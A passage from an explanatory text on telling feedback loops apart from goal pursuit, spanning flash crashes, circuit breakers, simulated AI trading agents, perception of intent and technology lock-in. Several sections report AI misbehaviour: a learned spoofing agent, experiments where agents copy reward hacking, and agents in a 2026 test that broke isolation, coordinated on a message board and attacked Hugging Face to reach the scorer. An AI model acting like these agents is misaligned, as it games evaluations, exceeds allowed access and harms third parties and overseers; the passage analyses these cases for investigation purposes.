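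Finding such a pattern requires records that identify each account. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* recommends that regulators use statistics that depend on the order of price changes, such as the variance ratio, which shows whether rises tend to follow rises. These statistics can reveal trend-following from prices alone, but they can't identify who is exploiting it. Byrd points out that public market data are anonymous, so nobody can use them to trace two orders to the same trader.

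The most direct test is to stop a participant from keeping its gains and see whether cascades become rarer. They should if the participant was causing them for profit, but not if it was a bystander. In Byrd's market, reducing the agent's reward for spoofing lowered its score from 0.755 to 0.072. Confiscating the ordinary traders' $7 million would not have changed how profitable the spoofing was.

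*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing as a choice that depends on such incentives. In the model, a trader's honest order may go unfilled because too few people want to trade, and the trader can use misleading orders to attract others. Spoofing should therefore be less common when honest orders are easy to fill, and an investigator could check this by comparing markets or times of day.

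A change in incentives can also make an instigator switch methods, so the investigator should watch the victims' losses as well as the forbidden behaviour. The investigator should also change the suspect's incentives without changing the loop. A ban on cancelling orders would stop this form of spoofing, but it would also drive away honest traders who need to cancel, and the market could become more fragile even with nobody manipulating it. In the office, the landlord could switch to a contract with a flat monthly fee, so that the supplier would pay for any waste while the two thermostats went on counteracting each other. If a technician then turned up unasked to correct the settings, the landlord would have good reason to suspect that the supplier had sent him.

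## Halting the process and watching what follows

Shutting down both units in the overheated office stops the waste, whatever its cause, and what happens afterwards helps identify that cause. If the units go back to full power as soon as someone turns them on, the loop is intact and can explain the waste without anyone intending it. If portable heaters turn up in the corridors while the units are still off, someone is probably causing the waste on purpose.

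Pausing a runaway loop stops it, because each reaction triggers the next, but the loop will start again afterward unless something changes during the pause to bring its gain below 1. If the two Amazon sellers had switched off their programs for a week, the spiral would have resumed at the same 27% a round, because each program responded only to the other's current price, which would still have been there.

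In a market, a pause can stop a runaway sell-off by giving slower participants time to return. Suppose every 100 contracts that traders sell in a panic lead to another 120 sales, because few buyers want to keep what they buy. After five rounds, 100 sales have become 249. Then a pause lets investors notice the low price and place orders, and every 100 sales now lead to only 60 more. Five rounds later, the 249 have shrunk to 19, even though the traders who panicked may be following the same rules as before.

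Pausing a system does not remove its goal. If someone held William James's Romeo for an hour at the wall between him and Juliet, he would spend the hour looking for a ladder. AI agents have also worked around restrictions, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026, so halting such a system may only delay it.

### Five seconds in May 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses a process automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. CME's Stop Logic, the circuit breaker that stopped E-mini trading on 6 May 2010, guards against cascades of stop-loss orders by starting a pause when such orders would otherwise trade at prices too far below the current one. IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. New buy orders could therefore collect, and according to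 FIA, a futures industry trade association, the exchange could then match them with the waiting stop-loss orders. The pause began at 2:45:28, when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day.

The best evidence that the pause helped is that prices recovered while the large seller kept selling. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, and FOW reports that it continued until 2:51. It therefore sold around 6,700 contracts a minute during the recovery, compared with about 2,700 a minute before. The price rose anyway, so the change must have come from other traders. Until the pause, there were too few lasting buyers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those building positions bought only about 50,000.

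The five-second pause was too short to interrupt the program's feedback loop. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and the pause removed only about a twelfth of a minute's trading. A pause of more than a minute would have reduced its target to zero, and it would have resumed selling only after others began trading. Five seconds could interrupt only the much faster loop, in which falling prices triggered stop-loss orders and drove buyers away.

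The market recovered only partly. FIA reports that the gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near those prices remained much lower than before. The gain had apparently fallen far enough for the price to recover, though the market might have been nearly as fragile if another large sale had followed.

It is hard to tell from this one event whether the pause ended the fall, because circuit breakers act only after a steep drop, when bargain hunters are also most likely to step in. The low point came exactly at the pause, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The pause also covered only one market, so the feedback loops in individual shares kept running, and Accenture's shares fell to one cent minutes later.

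FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That is enough time for a trading program to place a new order, but barely enough for a person to read a headline.

### Fifteen minutes in March 2020

The United States also has circuit breakers for its whole stock market, which it adopted in 1988 after the Dow lost more than 20% in a day in October 1987. According to MIT Sloan, the current limits are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

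Falling prices set off a trading halt only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. No fall has ever set off the 13% halt, so on all four days the decline slowed or reversed before that point. This is consistent with the halts working, but also with investors having finished adjusting to the news. The finance professor Hui Chen found no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices neared the 7% limit, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

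Prices fell again after each of the first three halts, by enough to trigger another within days. These repeated falls do not show that the market was pursuing lower prices, because the pandemic was getting worse and a 15-minute pause in trading could not change that.

### A halt that speeds up the fall

China introduced a circuit breaker with a limit of only 5% in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. The market hit the limit on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished the rule.

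Many traders suspect that prices are drawn towards the limit that triggers a trading halt, which they call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (summarized by MIT Sloan), explains how this could happen. Their model compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so they are less willing to hold shares when one seems close. As they sell, the price has to fall further to attract buyers willing to take the risk. That brings the limit closer, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

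A limit on price falls can help cause the halt it triggers. Suppose bad news would lower prices by 2% if nobody reacted to the fall, and the market's gain is 0.5. The total fall is 2% / (1 − 0.5), or 4%, which is short of the Chinese limit of 5%. If fear of a halt raises the gain to 0.65, the total fall becomes 5.7% and trading stops. With a 7% limit, trading would continue even at the higher gain.

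The researchers also measured how far the market was from the nearest limit in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the distance shrank, trading increased, prices became more volatile, and large moves were more often downward. Some of this would happen without a limit, since a market close to the limit has already fallen a long way that day. Volatility also rose faster and faster near the limit, which fits the magnet effect better, though the US market has come that close only a few times.

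Chen recommends setting wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile. He also thinks a circuit breaker should monitor direct signs of disorderly trading as well as the price, because a large fall can be a reasonable response to bad news.

The magnet effect can look like goal pursuit because people respond to the obstacle by finding a way around it. An investor who fears being unable to sell at 5% sells at 4%, or sells something similar in another market. Each investor's goal is to get out in time, but the market as a whole has no goal of falling. If a large fund offered to buy everyone's shares at yesterday's price, the sellers would accept and the fall would end. None of them would look for another way to bring prices down, as they would if lower prices were the goal.

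### A market full of AI advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent reads the news, forms views on 20 large US companies, checks its client's risk and trades. The simulation takes the companies' underlying returns from the years 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades push prices up or down. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices become more variable. Thirty per cent have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%.

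Kohli first works out how automatic selling rules could amplify a fall in prices. The multiplier is again 1 / (1 − gain), so a fall doubles at a gain of 0.5 and grows twentyfold at 0.95. The gain depends on the agents' share of the market, how many of them have such a rule, how much they sell under it when prices drop, and how far that selling lowers the price.

Suppose a client has $100, with $60 of it in shares, and never wants to have less than $80. That leaves a cushion of $20, and the agent's rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares. If share prices drop by 10%, the client loses $6, so the cushion shrinks to $14 and the target holding to $42. The shares are now worth $54, so the agent sells $12 of them. Ignoring the drop from $60 to $54 would give a sale of $18 and overstate the feedback gain by half.

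The gain grows in proportion to the agents' share of the market. If it were 0.4 with a 5% share, it would be 0.8 with a 10% share, and the multiplier would rise from 1.7 to 5. At a 12.5% share, the gain would reach 1 and, in theory, the fall would never stop.

The full simulation is less alarming because four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far, so the gain drops as a sell-off grows. Kohli found no runaway selling when the agents' share was 15% or less. Even in a harsher version, where every agent had a selling rule, price moves were proportional to sales and the agents' share was 20%, the estimated gain was only 0.06. That estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's return, so it may miss slower feedback through volatility. Still, most of the damage in the simulation seems to come from agents reacting the same way to the same fall, and much less from agents reacting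 to one another. A pause interrupts the selling that agents set off in one another, but it can only spread out the selling they all do in response to the same fall.

Kohli measured the damage by the five-day fall that the agents' own trading caused, taking the level that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This tail loss was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as with automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. The table shows how much each remedy changed the tail loss, with margins of error between 3 and 6 percentage points.

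| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| Much more personalized advice | +6% |
| Large random errors added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading under stress | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

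Using different AI models doesn't help prevent market-wide falls, because the agents' views mostly move money from one company's shares to another's. The whole market falls when risk rules require many agents to sell everything at once, and agents using different models can have identical rules. Having several providers does limit the damage when one of them goes wrong. In the simulation, a five-day error at a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the market by about 1%, compared with 0.2% when the error was at one of ten equal providers.

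The best remedy also depended on the rule. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by 19%. When all had drawdown rules, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite.

The cap is a kind of circuit breaker triggered by the agents' trading rather than by the price. Once their combined trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, it limits them to 10%, while everyone else trades as usual. The cap applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two remedies. A tighter cap reduced the tail loss by 59%, but it was in force on more than half of all days, making it more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. Firms would have to report only their total trades, with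 some random noise added to protect clients' privacy.

The cap is based directly on trading, so it partly addresses Chen's objection to limits based on price alone. But the simulation can't show whether the cap would create its own magnet effect, because the agents follow fixed rules and don't anticipate it. A real agent that could see total trading approaching 20% would have a reason to sell before the cap took effect.

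Kohli also replayed past crashes with the agents added. With a 10% share of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 fall from about 40% to 48%. The three remedies together reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although the margin of error on the second figure is as large as the figure. The agents slightly reduced the 2008 fall, because they sold early and had started to buy again before prices reached the bottom. In this model, the agents are therefore most dangerous in sudden crashes.

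### Warnings from central banks

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. She warned that agents could worsen a crisis if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that may reveal which features of agents cause herding.

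Her colleague Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had separated these two dangers in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he said that trading agents could make markets brittle because they all behave alike, or their incentives could conflict with the public good. According to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, a report by the committee illustrates the second danger with trading bots that might learn volatility is profitable and act to cause it.

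A market-wide halt works much better against runaway selling than against learned deception. If many agents sell because they share a model, a pause gives other investors time to buy. But an agent like Byrd's, which learned to mislead other traders, would still have its learned strategy when trading resumed. Someone would have to find that agent and retrain it or shut it down.

The warnings have become stronger, but they are still mostly about the future. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Breeden said in June that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly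 for lower-risk work such as research.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also covered both dangers in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Coglianese (2026), in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, reports that he mentioned herding as well as self-learning algorithms that could manipulate markets. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he thought a flaw in widely used models could disrupt many firms at once, though he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

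Barr also warned that agents could compress a bank run into minutes by moving clients' money as soon as they noticed signs of trouble, according to now財經's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). He called for technical limits on what agents can do and for proof that clients have agreed to specific actions. These safeguards work before a run starts, which is an advantage when a regulator would have only minutes to order a halt. An agent that expects a bank to freeze withdrawals also has the same reason to hurry as an investor near China's 5% limit.

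### Interpreting what happens next

| Process | Prediction after a halt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A loop whose gain falls during the halt | It dies out | E-mini prices in May 2010 |
| A loop with the same rules and conditions as before | It restarts in the same way | The two Amazon sellers, after a week's pause |
| Participants with goals of their own but no common goal | They find other routes, and the old outcome returns only as a side effect | Investors near China's 5% limit |
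| A group that pursues the outcome | It reaches the same outcome by another route, with some members making up for others if necessary | Flint's builders, who would carry bricks by hand if their crane stopped |

A process that restarts may have a cause that the halt didn't affect, as in March 2020. It also matters who restarted it. If an engineer turns the pricing programs back on every time they stop, the engineer is causing the process to persist.

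Use of another route is better evidence of a goal, but only if the halt caused it. While the E-mini market was paused, selling continued in individual shares, but that selling had started before the pause and would have happened without it. An observer should therefore record which routes were in use before the halt and check whether the halt increases activity on any of them.

A process that dies out after a halt can mislead in the opposite way. Other things may have changed during the halt. On 6 May 2010, late price reports also affected traders, if Aldrich and his co-authors are right. A system with a goal may also be waiting, or may need time to learn a new route. When Calvano's pricing programs met unfamiliar partners, their profits collapsed and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. An observer who stopped after the first thousand periods would have concluded that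 the high prices would not return.

Many of these problems disappear in a simulation, where an experimenter can pause one copy of the market and not the other, much as Tran and Yu did with forced price cuts. Pausing at random moments, rather than only after steep falls, would show how much of the recovery is due to the pause. To look for a magnet effect, the experimenter could tell the agents about the limit in one copy but not in the other, then compare how they trade before the market reaches it.

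## Avoiding misreadings of intent

Most real incidents happen once, with no second copy to pause or alter, so people have to judge them from records and other people's accounts. They can wrongly infer intent or overlook it. In the overheated office, a tenant who sees the electricity bill may suspect the supplier of a plot when the two thermostats were only counteracting each other. Or the landlord may blame bad settings, correct them, and never find out that the supplier had bribed the technician.

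### Shapes that seem to have motives

The best-known demonstration that people readily see purpose is a film of about two and a half minutes, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by photographing cardboard shapes and moving them slightly between exposures. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others saw living things, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story.

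The researchers asked a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman.

These viewers had some reason to see intent, because the people who moved the cardboard had arranged a fight and a chase. A third group gives better evidence of over-attribution, because its 44 members watched the film backwards, and nobody had designed the reversed movements to tell a story. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One described a prisoner and his executioner, and another described parents arguing over a child. When observers agree that there is a purpose but not on what it is, they may well be supplying it themselves.

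Some people are more prone than others to see intent that isn't there. Yale Scientific describes a 2024 study in which people watched moving dots and judged whether one was chasing another. Those prone to paranoia, or to seeing purposes in general, reported chases that weren't there. The study's paper, *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision*, suggests that therapists might work on low-level perception instead of reasoning. If the error arises in perception, telling people to think harder won't reliably correct it.

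### When it helps to assume a goal

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended attributing goals to systems, within limits. He argued that we can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, assuming that it acts rationally. A person playing against a chess program can't follow its circuits or code, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and notices threats. Dennett held that if this last strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

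Daniel Dennett, who proposed predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, also saw how this strategy could be abused. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it. A goal is worth attributing only if it helps predict something that a simpler description misses.

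The two Amazon sellers' programs fail this test. If we assume they want a high price, we can predict only that the price of the fly book will rise, but we can predict both the rise and the later fall from the two multipliers.

Dennett's standard is less demanding than Okasha's because it doesn't require any particular internal feature. For someone who has to intervene, good predictions are often enough if they are made before the outcome.

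### The Wayfair cabinets

In July 2020, social media users accused the online furniture shop Wayfair of trafficking children. Snopes' *Is Wayfair Trafficking Children Via Overpriced Items?* (2020) traces the rumour to a Reddit post of 9 July, which pointed out that some storage cabinets cost more than $10,000 and suggested trafficking as a possible explanation. Spring's BBC article *Wayfair* dates the first claims to 14 June and attributes them to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Other users then found that some cabinets had the same names as missing children. According to Funke (2020), people shared such posts hundreds of thousands of times within about a week, although several of the children's cases had already been resolved.

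The matching names that seemed to confirm the theory were almost certain to turn up whether or not it was true, so they were no evidence for it. If one child in 1,000 has a particular first name, about 20 of every 20,000 reports of missing children will be for a child with that name. Financial records or witnesses could have supported the accusation, but Snopes notes that it had neither.

*What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?* (Morris, 2020) lists several ordinary reasons for strange prices. Pricing programs may react to each other, as they did with the fly book. A seller that has run out of a product may set an absurd price instead of removing the listing, and a shop may display one expensive item to make another look cheap. None of these explains the cabinets, which Wayfair said were industrial-grade and correctly priced. The company temporarily removed them to rename them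 and improve their descriptions. It would also have been wrong to blame a runaway loop because one had caused the fly book's price.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When many AI agents misbehave at once, there are at least three possible explanations. Some may have picked up the behaviour from others (contagion). They may all react to the same situation in the same way, whether or not they see each other (shared disposition). Or they may be working together towards an outcome (coordinated pursuit).

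Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to measure the first of these. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. He gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

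Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from live teams, so they may overstate how much seeing an accepted cheat leads agents to cheat. Teams whose records showed only honest work may have had problems that were harder to cheat on.

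Vaid's planted records give a fairer comparison, because he decided which agents saw a cheat.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For Luna, the model in most of the experiments, a single example added 52 percentage points to a rate that was already 44%. The starting rate was far above 7% because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy. Shared disposition therefore accounts for much of Luna's cheating and very little of GPT-4.1's. Claude Opus 5.5 showed neither the disposition to cheat nor the tendency to copy, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

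An example of cheating could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that it is allowed or by showing them how, and the experiments support both explanations. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that saw them still cheated. The rejections showed that cheating was not allowed, but the agents could still copy the working code.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, growing by about 40% a round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did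 when the record was empty.

Nothing in these results suggests that the agents were pursuing a goal together. When the planted cheater recommended its method in a team chat, the amount of cheating did not change. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, whereas a group trying to cheat would have looked for another way. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

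### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test in which they had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

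The agents were apparently after a passing score, although OpenAI's initial account, as summarized by The Decoder, was that they wanted to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They carried on because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

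METR also used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
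| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Models' written reasoning can also leave out the real causes of their actions. The agents' actions after they had the answers are therefore better evidence of their goal than their written reasoning.

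Contagion is harder to measure here than in Vaid's experiments because METR studied only agents that had used the board, and so had no comparison group to show how many would have attacked alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it".

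Agents with the same dispositions could produce much of the same pattern without imitating each other. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Identical agents with similar impossible tasks may well have similar ideas. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. A third then inspected a mailbox and copied the design. Someone who saw only the growing number of mailboxes would have assumed that the second agent was copying too.

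The evidence for coordinated pursuit is stronger. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The agents also made up for one another's failures. In one team, only one agent had permission to maintain a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy, for which the first agent later thanked it.

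But the group did not always compensate. After the main coordinators' runs ended on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. The 700 agents were pursuing something together, but less reliably than a single agent would.

### What each mistake costs

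Treating a cascade as a plan misplaces blame. After the Wayfair rumour, calls about the imaginary scheme strained a US trafficking hotline's resources, and a woman posted a video to refute claims that she was missing, according to Local 10's *Baseless Wayfair child-trafficking theory spreads online* (2020).

Looking for a ringleader among AI agents can leave most of the copying in place. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalized the agent responsible reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Early warnings reduced cheating much more. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest teammate posted a warning, and only 2 did after two teammates posted warnings. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated. Vaid recommends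 accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would interrupt the loop without anyone having to identify a culprit.

Bargaining with a feedback loop is futile. No offer could have led the two Amazon programs to lower their prices, because neither program could process offers. A buyer with a complaint should have written to the programs' owners, who could consider an offer.

The opposite mistake is to fix a fault and leave the goal in place. If OpenAI had concluded that its agents were only seeking solutions, it might have locked the solutions away, and the agents would still have had the goal of learning how the scorer worked. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, one of the remaining agents planned to wait until the service recovered, and another considered getting a new credential. Agents also gained deeper access to one of OpenAI's own systems that day, though METR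 doesn't say that the lockout caused this. A human participant's role can take much longer to detect. Navinder Sarao's part in the 2010 crash went unnoticed for years.

Confusing the three explanations also leads to the wrong remedy. Separating the agents stops contagion and makes coordination difficult, but it doesn't change a disposition that each agent has on its own. Addressing that disposition requires retraining the model or changing the task, for example by removing problems that nobody can solve honestly.

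An investigation may be worth its cost even when a system seems unlikely to be pursuing a goal. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. If overlooking a goal-seeking system would cost $10 million, a $400,000 investigation that would reliably find one is worthwhile whenever the chance of a goal is above 4%.

### Questions for reading an incident report

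A month before its report came out, METR called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose, according to The Decoder. Its agreement with OpenAI covered only part of this. The seven agreed questions were about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun it with one condition changed, as researchers did with pricing programs.

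Readers of such a report can ask:

1. *What did similar agents do when they had no contact with the others?* Without this comparison, contagion and shared disposition look alike.
2. *What had each participant seen before it acted?* An agent can't have copied something it hadn't seen.
3. *How did the participants think someone would judge their work?* One sentence about acceptance changed the behaviour of Vaid's agents, and a check that didn't exist drove much of the activity in July.
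4. *Did they stop once they had what they supposedly wanted?* If they carried on, the report may have the motive wrong.
5. *When one participant dropped out, did another take over its work?* This is better evidence of a common goal than a large number of participants.
6. *Would the same evidence have turned up if the explanation were false?* The names of the Wayfair cabinets would have matched missing children's names in any case.
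7. *Who chose the period, supplied the records and could remove text?* OpenAI did all three in METR's investigation, although METR stated that the redactions, apart from those it marked, left out nothing important to its conclusions.

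## Checking for lock-in through increasing returns

Correcting the thermostats in the overheated office saves less once the landlord has a bigger boiler and a long supply contract with a minimum charge. After a few more decisions like these, keeping the waste may be cheaper than ending it. This is lock-in, the simplest way for a runaway loop to become stable.

Lock-in usually comes from increasing returns, which means that each adoption makes the next more attractive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so others do the same. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, but nobody could have predicted which. Economists call such an outcome path dependent because it depends on the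 order of past events as well as present conditions.

### Drawing balls from an urn

The Pólya urn shows how early luck can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first ball drawn is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next is red with probability 2/3. The chance of having three red balls and one blue after two draws is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of three blue and one red is the same, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. The possible splits remain equally likely as the urn fills, so when it holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

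In any single urn, though, the share of red balls settles. The first added ball moves it from 50% to 67% or 33%, but a ball added to 100 others moves it by less than one percentage point. One urn may settle near 71% red and another near 12%.

If something changes the urn's mix of colours after it has settled, later draws don't tend to restore it, because the chance of drawing a colour always equals its current share. For example, if the urn has 70 red balls and 30 blue, and someone adds 40 blue ones, the red share falls to 50% and has no tendency to return to 70%. With 7,000 red and 3,000 blue, the same 40 balls lower the red share only to 69.7%, but this is only because the urn holds so many more balls.

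One colour can take over the urn only if the leading colour's share of the new balls exceeds its share of the balls already there. Suppose someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of the majority colour. If 60% of the balls in the urn are red, the new ball is red 64.8% of the time, so red's share tends to grow until nearly every ball is red. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used a general version of the urn to explain how one keyboard layout could displace the others.

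### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) applied this reasoning to people choosing between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half of them prefer A by 10 units, and the rest prefer B by 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for those who come later.

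At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves back and forth randomly. Once B leads by 11 users, even people who prefer A choose B, because its larger number of users outweighs their preference. Every newcomer after that chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. If A gets 11 ahead first, the reverse happens.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for A's chance of winning, but with a sign reversed. With the sign corrected, the chance is A's lead plus 11, divided by 22. That is 50% at the start, 73% when A is 5 ahead and 95% when it is 10 ahead. From an even start, lock-in takes 121 adopters on average. If the preferences were 20 units instead of 10, lock-in would take 441 adopters on average, so stronger preferences delay it but don't prevent it.

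Arthur pointed out in an earlier paper that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When B first leads by 11, paying newcomers slightly more than 1 unit to choose A would win back those who prefer it. After another 100 adopters, the payment would have to exceed 101 units. A government could guarantee that the market tips to A by paying every newcomer enough to choose A until it led by 11. This would cost about 231 units if the payments started as soon as B locked in, and about 7,400 if they started 100 adopters later.

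### Whether the worse technology can win

In this model neither technology is better for everyone, but Arthur also described a case where one is. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs. A's payoff is 10 for each of its first ten adopters and rises by 1 with each later group of ten. B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 per group. Every newcomer chooses A because its payoff is higher at that moment. The first hundred adopters together get 1,450 from A but would have got 1,750 from B.

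Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a mistake is avoidable only if somebody knows these numbers. That person can buy the rights to B and pay people to adopt it early. The first ten would need slightly more than 6 units each and the next ten slightly more than 3, or about 90 in total. After the first thirty adopters, B is worth more to each new adopter than A's starting value of 10. This difference adds up to 840 units over the next seventy adopters, and the owner can charge them for part of it.

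Arthur's model excludes this solution by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history often matters, and that people sometimes regret choices they had good reason to make, but doubt that markets often stay with a worse product when people know of a better one and could feasibly switch.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed it in the early 1870s for a typewriter whose metal typebars tended to jam, and the arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine. By David's account, not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s, and rivals soon offered other layouts.

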